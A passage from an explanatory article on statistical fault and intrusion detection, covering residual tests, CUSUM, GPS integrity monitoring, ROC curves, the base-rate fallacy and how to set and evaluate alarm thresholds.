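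These figures assume that the model is exact. Ding and colleagues examined the effect of model errors using their rig of three connected tanks. They allowed for errors of up to 3.3% in the dimensions and flow coefficients, and set the thresholds high enough that these errors alone should not cause an alarm. They then created a 5% leak in one tank and, separately, a 7% blockage in a connecting pipe.

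A detector using the Kalman filter missed both faults. A second detector, with a filter designed to cope better with model error, caught the leak but missed the blockage. A third used the same filter as the second but lowered its threshold as the residual grew, and it caught both. Ding and colleagues proposed the third detector themselves, and two faults on one rig are not enough to show that it is better in general. The test does show that allowing for a slightly wrong model can hide a real leak.

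A Kalman filter is designed to minimise the error of its estimates when nothing is wrong, which is a different goal from detecting faults. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) identifies several situations in which another filter does better on a measure that combines detection rate and false alarm rate.

### Adding up small residuals

The chi-squared test evaluates each reading separately. With a threshold of 19.2, the leak of 5.6 cm³ a second has only about a 1 in 2,800 chance of triggering an alarm on any one reading, so the alarm takes 47 minutes on average. But the leak shifts every reading in the same way, so a monitor that combines evidence from many readings can detect it much sooner.

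The statistician E. S. Page published such a method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

$$S_k=\max(0,\;S_{k-1}+z_k-b)$$

The running sum $S_k$ (not the covariance $S$) starts at zero. At each reading, the monitor adds the score $z_k$ and subtracts a fixed allowance $b$, but never lets the sum fall below zero. When the sum passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the sum. On a healthy plant, the average of $z_k$ equals the number of sensors, here 1. Murguia and Ruths proved that if $b$ is larger than this number, the sum does not grow without limit on a healthy plant. Making $b$ only slightly larger makes the test sensitive to small faults, but also to small errors in the model.

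Here are six readings taken during the leak, with $b=1.5$:

| Reading | Residual (mm) | $z_k$ | $S_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.1 | 4.41 | 2.91 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 1.96 | 3.37 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0.09 | 1.96 |
| 5 | −1.8 | 3.24 | 3.70 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 2.56 |

No single score comes close to 19.2, but the leak raises the average of $z$ from 1 to 2. The sum, which tended to fall by 0.5 per reading before the leak, now rises by 0.5 per reading on average.

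The CUSUM's false alarm rate has no exact formula, so Murguia and Ruths approximate it by dividing the range of the sum into small intervals and calculating the probability of moving from each interval to every other. In this example, a threshold of about 29 gives one false alarm a day. At that threshold, the leak triggers an alarm after about a minute on average, compared with 47 minutes for the single-reading test at the same false alarm rate.

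The CUSUM is slower than the chi-squared test to react to a sudden large fault. A single reading five standard deviations from its prediction has a score of 25, which triggers the chi-squared test immediately. If the CUSUM's sum was at zero, the same reading raises it only to 23.5, and the sum falls again if the next readings are normal. In some uses, a late alarm is useless. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), which deals with satellite navigation, counts any detection after the permitted delay as a miss.

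*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies a compromise that adds up the scores over a fixed number of recent readings. With a window of one reading, this detector is the ordinary chi-squared test, and with a long window it behaves more like a CUSUM. The sum also has a chi-squared distribution, so its threshold is easy to calculate. With a window of 60 readings, a false alarm rate of 1 in 86,400 needs a threshold of about 118. The leak raises the average sum from 60 to 120, so once the window has filled with readings taken during the leak, the sum is above the threshold about half the time. But neighbouring windows share all but one of their readings, so false alarms come in clusters, and 1 divided by the false alarm rate no longer gives the average time between clusters.

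Like the Mahalanobis distance, all three tests miss readings that are too ordinary. For example, an intruder who replaces each reading with the filter's own prediction scores zero every time. Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, address this gap by recording whether each score is above or below a reference value, such as the median. On a healthy system, each score is equally likely to fall above or below the median. One counter tracks an excess of scores above the reference value, and another tracks an excess below it. Each counter resets when it reaches a limit, and the monitor checks whether the resets occur at the expected rate. Scores that are always zero, or always just below the alarm threshold, make one counter reset far too often. Bonczek and Bezzo tested the method in simulations of a ground vehicle.

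### Satellite navigation

Aircraft receivers for the Global Positioning System (GPS) use a residual test called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It warns the pilot directly when a satellite broadcasts a plausible but wrong signal, for instance because its clock has failed. Ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct such a signal, according to *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for pilots.

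A receiver measures its distance to each satellite by timing the signal. It has to solve for four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With four satellites, the solution fits all four distances exactly even if one of them is wrong, so the residuals are zero and can't be used to detect the error. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can find the position that best fits all five distances, calculate what each distance should be from there, and compare these predictions with the measurements. With $n$ satellites, the weighted sum of squared residuals has a chi-squared distribution with $n-4$ degrees of freedom when nothing is wrong.

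This test bases its prediction on other measurements made at the same moment, so a constant error doesn't fade from the residuals as it does in the tank. A barometric altimeter can replace one satellite.

Officials allow RAIM's test to miss at most 1 dangerous fault in 1,000. Lee and Van Dyke's *Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159*, a study for a US aviation standards committee, explains why. The safety requirement allows one undetected dangerous position error per 10 million hours. The GPS specification allowed up to three serious unannounced failures a year across all the satellites, of which a user can typically see eight. That is roughly one failure per 10,000 hours among the satellites in view, so missing no more than 1 in 1,000 of them meets the requirement.

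An error in a satellite's signal can move the calculated position a long way while barely changing the residuals, depending on where the satellite is in the sky. The receiver therefore calculates a protection level, the position error that RAIM has at least a 99.9% chance of detecting even when the failed satellite is the one whose failure is hardest to detect. It compares this level with the limit for the current phase of flight. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026) gives the limits as 2.0 nautical miles over oceans and en route, 1.0 near an airport, and 0.3 on an approach without precise vertical guidance. RAIM is unavailable if the protection level is above the limit, even if the residuals are small.

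Pilots therefore see two kinds of warning. One means that the test found an inconsistency, and the other means that there are too few satellites to run the test. Many detectors lack the second kind, which is valuable because the absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the monitor could have detected the fault.

Lee and Van Dyke tried relaxing the rule so that the 1-in-1,000 limit applied to the average miss rate over all satellites. In one of their examples, the worst of five satellites has a miss rate of 2 in 1,000, which fails the existing rule, but the average is 0.6 in 1,000. The change made RAIM available only slightly more often. Miss rates rise steeply as the satellites' positions become less favourable, so one bad satellite usually pushes the average over the limit too.

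False alerts have their own limit. Joerger, Racelis and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM*, point out that without this limit, designers could make the monitor more sensitive by issuing frequent alerts, and the interruptions could themselves make flying less safe. The ARAIM TSG, an EU–US group working on an advanced version of RAIM, cites an international limit of 8 in a million per 15 seconds on the risk of an unplanned interruption during approaches with vertical guidance down to 200 feet. False alerts may account for only part of that risk. For the same approaches, Blanch et al. (2012) report that if the vertical error exceeds 35 metres, the pilot must receive a warning within six seconds, with a probability greater than $1-10^{-7}$.

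Joerger and colleagues cite a tentative limit of one interruption per 100,000 hours for en-route use of the advanced system. They divide this risk among all the tests in an hour. If the receiver monitors ten possible faults and the hour contains 360 effectively independent checks, each threshold has to be about 5.9 standard deviations, compared with 4.4 for the tank at one false alarm a day.

Errors in satellite signals change slowly, so successive readings are similar and the number of independent checks has to be estimated. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) uses simulation to calculate the probability of a false alert per reading under these conditions.

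With six satellites, many receivers can also find the faulty one and carry on without it. The receiver leaves out each satellite in turn and repeats the test on the other five. Every group that contains the faulty satellite should have large residuals, so the receiver excludes the satellite missing from the group with the smallest residuals. If noise leads it to exclude a healthy satellite, it goes on navigating with the faulty one.

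This procedure relies on the good measurements agreeing with one another and the bad one differing from them. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) notes that the classic algorithms assume at most one faulty measurement. More recent methods, including the one in *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), handle several faults at once, as well as errors that don't follow a bell curve.

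Forged signals are harder to detect because an attacker who imitates all the satellites can make every measured distance consistent with the same false position. The FAA describes RAIM as only partially effective against such signals and warns that air traffic control may be the only way to notice that an aircraft is not where its instruments show it.

### One residual, many causes

A residual shows that a prediction and a measurement disagree, but it does not show which of them is wrong. Suppose the tank's residuals have averaged −1 mm for the past minute. Any of these could be the reason:

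- Water is leaking out at 5.6 cm³ a second.
- The pump is delivering 5.6 cm³ a second less than its command.
- The gauge is drifting, so that its reading slips by a little under 0.4 mm a second.
- The outlet passes 9.5% more water than the model assumes.
- An intruder is subtracting a slowly growing amount from the readings on their way to the monitor.

The leak and the weak pump have exactly the same effect on the residuals because both reduce the tank's net inflow by the same amount. The other causes have such similar effects that a minute of noisy data would not distinguish them. If the outlet is the cause, the fault could be in the plant, because the pipe has worn since the engineers measured it, or in the model, because they measured it badly.

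Murguia and Ruths use a single symbol, $\delta_k$, for both a sensor fault and a sensor attack, because either one adds something to the reading. But an intruder who knows the model can choose readings that keep $z$ just under the threshold, or shift the readings gradually. Bonczek and Bezzo cite a demonstration in which researchers used false GPS signals to steer a yacht slowly off its route.

### Telling faults apart

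Narrowing down the cause is called fault isolation, and it takes more than one residual. Suppose the tank has two gauges, A and B, each with its own Kalman filter, and the monitor also compares the two readings directly. Different faults then set off different combinations of alarms:

| Fault | A differs from B | Filter on A | Filter on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge A shifts | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
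| Gauge B shifts | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Water leaks out | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The direct comparison also makes up for a weakness of the filters. A constant error in gauge A fades from the residual of A's filter within seconds, but the two gauges' readings continue to differ until someone fixes one of the gauges.

The table can mislead if its list of faults is incomplete. A weak pump produces the same pattern as a leak, and so does an intruder who alters both readings by the same amount. A flow meter on the pump would distinguish a weak pump from a leak. *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) adds a residual detector at the plant, where the readings have not yet crossed the network, to distinguish faults from tampering. If a residual grows at the control centre but not at the plant, someone has probably altered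 the data in transit. This test fails if the intruder can also reach the equipment at the plant.

Another approach runs several Kalman filters in parallel. One models the system without faults, and each of the others models a particular fault. If the tank starts to lose 5.6 cm³ a second, the residuals of the filter that models this leak return to an average of zero, while those of the no-fault filter stay at −1 mm. The monitor picks the filter that predicts the readings best.

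Lee and Van Dyke reviewed a proposal to use such a bank in GPS receivers. The bank was effective at detecting and identifying the faults its designers had modelled, such as an error that grows steadily from some starting value. It could not guarantee the required detection rate for other faults, and the designers could not foresee every type. Lee and Van Dyke therefore preferred the ordinary consistency check, whose 99.9% guarantee holds whatever form a single satellite's error takes. Similarly, Murguia and Ruths avoid modelling the attacker because an attacker can produce any sequence of readings.

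RAIM can still exclude a faulty satellite because it only has to identify which satellite is faulty, not whether the cause is a failed clock or bad orbit data. The receiver can list every satellite in view, so under the single-fault assumption that list includes every possible location of the fault.

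## Choosing the alarm threshold: missed threats and false alarms

Raising the threshold on the water tank reduced false alarms but made faults harder to catch. Operators face the same kind of trade-off with any detector that produces a numerical score.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. Both rates are 0 when the threshold is so high that nothing triggers an alarm, and 1 when it is so low that everything does. A monitor that raised alarms at random would flag the same share of threats as of harmless events, so its points would fall on the diagonal between those two corners. A useful detector's curve has to lie above that diagonal.

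The middle column below gives points on the curve for the tank's single-reading test and a 3 mm fault, with the residual's usual standard deviation of 1 mm. The last column gives the values we would get if a better gauge and a steadier pump halved that standard deviation.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate, spread of 1 mm | Detection rate, spread of 0.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 98% | over 99.99% |
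| 5% | 85% | over 99.99% |
| 0.27% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 86,400 | 8% | 95% |

Raising the threshold means moving down a column, and each step gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults. Moving to the last column improves detection without adding false alarms, which no choice of threshold can do. Rescaling the score doesn't help either, because the curve depends only on how the score ranks events. The curve improves only if the detector gets better information, for example from a quieter sensor, a more accurate model, or several readings combined, as in the CUSUM.

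### The Neyman–Pearson rule

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out how to get the most detection for a given number of false alarms. Their rule fixes a limit $\alpha$ on the false alarm rate and looks for the test that detects the most threats within it:

$$\text{maximise } P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{threat})\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{harmless})\le\alpha$$

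The solution is to raise an alarm when

$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}>\eta$$

where $f_1(x)$ is the probability of the observation $x$ among threats, $f_0(x)$ is its probability among harmless events, and $\eta$ is the cutoff that brings the false alarm rate to $\alpha$. If many events sit exactly at the cutoff, the rule flags a random share of them to use up the allowance, as *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out.

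Suppose 1% of harmless logins come from rented servers and 0.5% from a very old browser. Among intruders, 40% use rented servers and 0.1% use the old browser. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the rule flags logins from rented servers and catches 40% of intruders. A detector that ranked logins by rarity alone would flag the old browser first, using up half the limit to catch 0.1% of intruders.

An anomaly detector usually has only $f_0$ to work with, so it can keep the false alarm rate within the limit but can't guarantee the best detection rate. The rule also takes $\alpha$ as given and doesn't use the base rate, so it can't show whether a 1% limit is strict or far too lax.

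### How rare threats swamp a good detector

Axelsson supplied the missing calculation for computer security. The small installation he imagined writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore

$$P(I)=\frac{2\times 10}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.00002$$

where $I$ means that a record belongs to an intrusion. Writing $A$ for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the precision:

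$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid\neg I)}$$

Take a detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000:

$$\frac{0.00002\times 1}{0.00002\times 1+0.99998\times 0.00001}\approx 0.667$$

About two thirds of its alarms are real (Axelsson gives 66%). If it detects only 70% of intrusive records, the precision is

$$\frac{0.00002\times 0.7}{0.00002\times 0.7+0.99998\times 0.00001}\approx 0.58$$

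Now suppose the security officer is willing to look at 100 false alarms a day. Here Axelsson counts in events of ten records each, so there are 100,000 events a day and 100 false alarms correspond to a rate of 0.001. Even with perfect detection, the precision is

$$\frac{0.00002\times 1}{0.00002\times 1+0.99998\times 0.001}\approx 0.02$$

A direct count gives the same answer, since the officer would see two real alarms among 102.

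Rewriting the theorem in terms of odds shows why the false alarm rate matters so much more than the detection rate:

$$\frac{P(I\mid A)}{P(\neg I\mid A)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)}\times\frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

When one record in 50,000 is intrusive, an alarm is as likely to be real as false only if the detection rate is about 50,000 times the false alarm rate. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the false alarm rate has to be about one in 50,000 or lower. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, raising detection from 70% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 58% to 67%. With detection at 100%, cutting the false alarm rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 increases that share from 17% to 67%.

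The absence of an alarm is much more reliable than an alarm, simply because almost all records are harmless. Even if the detector never raised an alarm, 99.998% of the records it passed would be harmless.

Axelsson compared his target of 70% detection at a false alarm rate of 0.00001 with the few published tests he could find. Both systems he classed as anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. In the weaker systems, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. A few other systems came close to the target, including a statistical model of the requests that programs make to the operating system, but he doubted that such results would generalise well.

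### Which assumptions matter

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an informed guess. If the installation had 20 intrusions a day instead of two, a detector that caught every intrusion but raised 100 false alarms a day would have a precision of 17% instead of 2%. That is still low, so his argument holds even if the true rate is ten times his guess.

The required false alarm rate depends more on the unit the detector scores. Suppose the same installation has 100 user sessions a day and two are intrusions. A detector that scores whole sessions and catches both intrusions can wrongly flag 1% of the harmless sessions and still have a precision of two thirds. The target of one in 100,000 therefore applies to detectors that score small events, not to detectors in general. Both cases produce about one false alarm a day. But a detector that scores whole sessions may have to wait until the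 session ends, and by then the intruder may have finished.

Counting false alarms by packet can exaggerate the work they create. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handles 12 alarms an hour, the network needs nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. This calculation assumes that someone investigates each flagged packet separately, but a single harmless file transfer can contain thousands of similar packets, which an analyst could dismiss together. Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller when counting by session and suggests that removing duplicate alarms might help, though he complains that researchers rarely check how much.

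The average number of false alarms is the same whether they arrive singly or in bursts, so Bayes' theorem doesn't require the records to be independent. Independence matters when converting rates per record into rates per intrusion. If each of an intrusion's ten records has a 70% chance of triggering an alarm and the chances are independent, at least one will almost certainly trigger it. If all ten depend on the same clue, the detector either flags them all or misses them all, and it catches only 70% of intrusions. Correlation also affects the choice of threshold, as with the tank's overlapping windows. *Data-Driven Threshold Machine* (2016) warns that a threshold set without accounting for correlation usually misses its intended false alarm level.

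Grouping alarms into incidents also changes the precision. At a false alarm rate of 0.00001 per record, the perfect detector flags 20 intrusive records and about 10 harmless ones a day. An analyst would see the 20 as two incidents. If the 10 false alarms are scattered, they remain ten incidents, so two of the twelve incidents, or 17%, are real. If they come from one harmless job, they form a single incident and the precision returns to two thirds. Axelsson's 66% therefore matches the share of real incidents the analyst sees only if false alarms cluster about as much as real ones.

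Grouping records into events can also reduce false alarms if the monitor waits for more evidence. With ten records per event and a false alarm rate of 0.001 per record, about 1,000 of the 100,000 daily events would contain at least one false alarm. If the monitor requires two alarms within the same event, and false alarms are independent, only about 4.5 harmless events a day would meet that requirement. The benefit disappears if a harmless cause, such as a software update, makes all ten records look anomalous at once.

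Another option is to run the check only where threats are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends this for decisions such as high-value transfers. In its example, one interaction in a thousand is an attack, and the defence stops 90% of attacks while interrupting one harmless interaction in a thousand. The defence's precision, the share of its interventions that are against real attacks, is 47.4%. By the same arithmetic, if one interaction in a hundred were an attack, the precision would be about 90%.

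### Which measures hide the problem

Researchers often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which Li and colleagues used to score image detectors. The AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random threat as more anomalous than a random harmless event, so the base rate doesn't affect it. It also gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 1, although in Axelsson's installation only rates below about 0.00002 are of much use.

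An operator who chooses the detector with the higher AUROC can end up with the worse one at a low false alarm rate. For example, one detector might give harmless events scores that follow a bell curve and threats scores that follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. Its AUROC is 0.98. Another might rank 70% of threats above every harmless event but score the remaining 30% just like harmless events, which gives it an AUROC of 0.85. At a false alarm rate of 0.00001, the first detects about 10% of threats with a precision of 17%, while the second detects 70% with a precision of 58%.

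Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give a milder case in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, where harmless events outnumber threats by 100 to 1. A detector that catches 99% of threats at a false alarm rate of 1% has an excellent-looking ROC curve, yet it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 threats it catches. The researchers also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures. Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector labels correctly, is an even worse measure, because a detector that never raised an alarm in Axelsson's installation would be 99.998% accurate.

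Arp and colleagues recommend plotting precision against detection rate, or computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a false alarm rate that staff could handle. The area under a precision curve, often reported as average precision, depends on the base rate of attacks in the test data, which may differ from the rate in deployment. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), Zhao and Hassan built a simple detector that scored an average precision of 0.993 on one collection of network events. Attacks made up 97.6% of the events in that test period, so random scores would have reached about 0.976. The detector caught no attacks when they limited the false alarm rate to 1%.

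McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that average precision is not generally better than AUROC for comparing models when one class is rare, and that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. An operator also can't tell from either metric how many alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

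A more useful approach is to recompute precision for a realistic base rate, using the detection and false alarm rates at that threshold. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) proposes this for attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic. In one of its tests, a third of the traffic samples were attacks. Its combined model caught 99.9% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.61%, which gives a precision of 98.8%. If one sample in a thousand were an attack, the same rates would give a precision of about 14%. The test network handled 340 traffic flows a second, so a false alarm rate of 0.61% means about two false alarms every second.

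Readers also have to check how a paper defines "false alarm rate". Erbacher found several conflicting definitions in the literature. One is the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus the precision. Under that definition, Axelsson's perfect detector has a false alarm rate of 33%, compared with 0.001% under the usual definition. The number of false alarms per hour or per day is harder to misread. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review covering industrial control systems, recommends reporting it along with the delay before detection and the number of alerts per event, but finds that researchers rarely do.

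### Damage instead of detection rate

An ROC curve assumes that the threats stay the same as the threshold moves. But an intruder who knows the threshold can stay below it, which makes the detection rate zero at any setting. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) therefore replaced the detection rate with the most damage an undetected intruder could do per unit of time, and plotted it against the average time between false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces this damage but makes false alarms more frequent. A better detector allows less damage at the same false alarm rate.

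They used the plot to compare detectors without memory, which test each residual separately, with detectors that accumulate evidence in a CUSUM. Most of the earlier work they surveyed had used the first kind. The comparison covered three settings:

- **A room-sized water treatment plant built for research.** In one tank, an error of more than 0.3 metres in the reported level could cause an overflow. The CUSUM kept the possible error below this margin with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. The detector without memory prevented an overflow only at thresholds that produced many false alarms.
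- **A working water utility in the United States with more than 100 controllers.** Urbina and colleagues recorded its network traffic and calculated how far an intruder could have shifted the signals. The CUSUM again allowed less damage for the same time between false alarms.
- **A simulation of frequency control in a power grid.** The CUSUM did better except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds.

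The three systems are very different, so their consistent results are good evidence for memory, though some of the figures are rough. The 170-minute figure comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms. Researchers also can't test attacks on recordings from a real plant, although these give the most reliable false alarm rates. They can test any attack in a simulation, but the false alarms are less realistic.

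Better models also helped. With a detailed nonlinear model at the research plant's acidity-control stage, the water stayed out of the dangerous range for more than five minutes of undetected interference, compared with less than three with a simpler linear model. At the utility, using a closely related signal to help predict another reduced the possible damage. The choice of controller mattered too. In the grid simulation, a controller that corrects accumulated error restored the normal frequency after an intruder tampered with the equipment that adjusts the frequency.

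The method can't always put an upper limit on the damage. If an intruder controls all the sensors and equipment, the residuals can stay at zero while the plant becomes unsafe, so no threshold on the residuals will help.

### Setting a threshold without examples of threats

The operator of a new detector often has plenty of normal data but no recorded threats. The operator can use the normal data to set the false alarm rate, but can't estimate the detection rate from them.

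The simplest method is to score normal events that the model did not train on and set the threshold at the highest score. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for detectors that trace how programs, files and network connections affect one another. With this method, one very unusual but harmless event can raise the threshold so high that the detector misses real attacks. A quantile, such as the score that 99% of normal events stay below, is less sensitive to such events.

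A quantile from a sample is only an estimate. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows that a threshold which just meets the false alarm limit on the sample often breaks it on new data. The remedy is to choose a somewhat higher score from the sorted list, so that the true rate stays within the limit with, say, 95% confidence. This takes a minimum amount of data, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains. Even the highest of $n$ independent normal scores gives too low a threshold if all $n$ happen to miss the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. To push that probability down to 5%, the operator needs

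$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a false alarm rate limit of 1%, 299 normal events are enough. For Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 normal events, or three days of events from the installation Axelsson describes. All of these events must be free of intrusions and typical of future events.

When data are scarcer, engineers turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. *LSTM-Based Anomaly Detection* (2019) explains the attraction. Under a weak condition, the extremes of very different distributions follow the same family of curves, so the engineer can model the tail without knowing the rest. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the engineer picks a preliminary cutoff $u$, fits a curve to the scores above it, and extends the curve to the desired false alarm rate $\alpha$:

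$$T=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{p_u}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right]$$

Here $T$ is the final threshold, $p_u$ is the share of normal scores above $u$, $\sigma$ describes how widely those scores spread, and $\xi$ describes how slowly the tail thins out. *FourStat* (2026) describes a related method that divides the data into blocks and fits a curve to the blocks' highest scores.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) applies the peaks-over-threshold method to measurements that spacecraft send back. It fits the curve to the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 such scores, and sets a target rate of 1%. The threshold can change by at most 5% from one stretch of data to the next.

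The curve is fairly safe to extend a short way but not a long way. Suppose $u=10$, $\sigma=2$ and $p_u=2\%$. For a target of 1%, the threshold is 11.4 if $\xi$ is close to 0 and 11.5 if $\xi=0.2$. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the corresponding thresholds are 25 and 46. An estimate of $\xi$ from 30 scores has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart from the data.

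Some operators start from the number of alarms instead. They can estimate what share of events are anomalies, then flag that share of events, choosing those with the highest scores. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) lists this as one option. It keeps the workload predictable, but if the monitor applies the share separately to each day's data, it raises the same number of alarms even on a day when nothing is wrong.

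### Why test results often fail to carry over

Some published results depend on a threshold that no operator could have chosen, because it was set using the labels of the test events. Zhao and Hassan examined a detector called Pikachu, which sets its threshold this way. It detected 59.6% of attack campaigns in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. When Zhao and Hassan instead chose the threshold using the first half of the period and tested on the second half, it detected none. On another dataset, the detection rate held up but the false alarm rate rose by 34.7 percentage points.

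Two of the detectors studied calculate their thresholds from a random sample of earlier events, so their performance depends partly on chance. Across ten different samples, one detector's detection rate varied by as much as 70.4 percentage points, although its data and settings were otherwise the same. Using one fixed sample makes the result repeatable, but that sample may still differ from later events. In the Los Alamos records, attacks made up 12.5% of the events available for setting the threshold and only 0.6% of the events in the test.

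A detector can also learn a quirk of the test data. Arp and colleagues trained a malware classifier on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and it detected 96.4% of the malware. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, it detected 84.6%. One of its strongest signs that an app was harmless had been the web address of Google's store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so anyone checking accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem.

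False alarm rates are especially likely to look better in a test than in operation, because harmless activity is less varied in a laboratory. Axelsson suspected this problem in an evaluation run for the US defence research agency DARPA. Detection rates fell sharply for unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not increase, probably because the background traffic had stayed the same. *HIDBench* (2026) tested language models as intrusion detectors on data from two later DARPA exercises. The second exercise had noisier records and more ambiguous attacks, and the models' mean precision was lower there, falling from 84% to 24% on one set of computers and from 78% to 7% on another.

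## Why an unusual event is not yet evidence of a threat

A detector bases its anomaly score on how probable an event is when everything is normal. To judge whether the event points to a threat, someone also has to estimate how probable it would be if a threat were present. For a single event $x$, the odds form of Bayes' theorem combines the two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(T\mid x)}{P(N\mid x)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(x\mid T)}{P(x\mid N)}$$

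The likelihood ratio is $P(x\mid T)/P(x\mid N)$, where $x$ is the event, $T$ is a threat and $N$ is normal use. The Neyman–Pearson rule compares this ratio with a cutoff. The event is evidence of a threat if the ratio is above 1 and evidence against one if it is below 1. The anomaly score reflects only the denominator, $P(x\mid N)$.

Suppose one login session in 100,000 at a company is an attack. Copying the file of encrypted passwords and printing on an odd paper size each happen in one normal session in 10,000. Attackers copy the password file in a tenth of their sessions, but they use the odd paper size no more often than anyone else.

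| | Copies the password file | Prints on odd paper |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in normal use | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Probability in an attack | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of attack beforehand | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Chance of attack afterwards | about 1% | 0.001% |

Both events have a surprisal of 13.3 bits, so a detector that ranks events by surprisal treats them as equally alarming. A rare event can even be reassuring. Perhaps one user in 10,000 watches the security training video twice, but an intruder would be even less likely to do so.

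Taking logarithms shows how much of the work the anomaly score does:

$$\log_2\frac{P(x\mid T)}{P(x\mid N)}=\text{surprisal in normal use}-\text{surprisal in an attack}$$

For the password file this is 13.3 − 3.3, or 10 bits of evidence. For the odd paper it is 13.3 − 13.3, or none. Surprisal can't be negative when events fall into separate categories, so an event can't provide more evidence of a threat than its surprisal in normal use. In this company, it would take 16.6 bits of evidence to make an attack as likely as not. Even if every attacker copied the password file, seeing it copied would raise the chance of an attack only to about 9%.

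A second event can add evidence. If the same account then uploads a large encrypted archive, and the upload also has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the chance of an attack rises from 1% to 91%. This calculation assumes that the two events are independent, both in normal use and in attacks. An administrator moving accounts to a new server might cause both events, and in that case the upload adds much less evidence.

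On 26 September 1983, early-warning satellites reported five American missiles on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had to estimate quickly how likely such a warning would be in a real attack. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes his reasoning in a set of case studies on nuclear decisions. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and data from other satellites matched. But Petrov assumed that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and more than one base, so the warning, though very improbable on a quiet night, was also improbable in a real attack. He reported a false alarm, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting onto the satellite's sensors. Petrov had other grounds for doubt, including the system's poor record and the lack of confirmation from radar, and he later said that he had put the odds at 50/50.

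### Horwich on surprise

Philosophers face the same problem when they try to explain what makes an event surprising. In *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, Baras (2018) compares two sequences of ten dice rolls, 1642346124 and 5555555555. A fair die has about a 1 in 60 million chance of producing each sequence, but only the run of fives makes people suspect the die.

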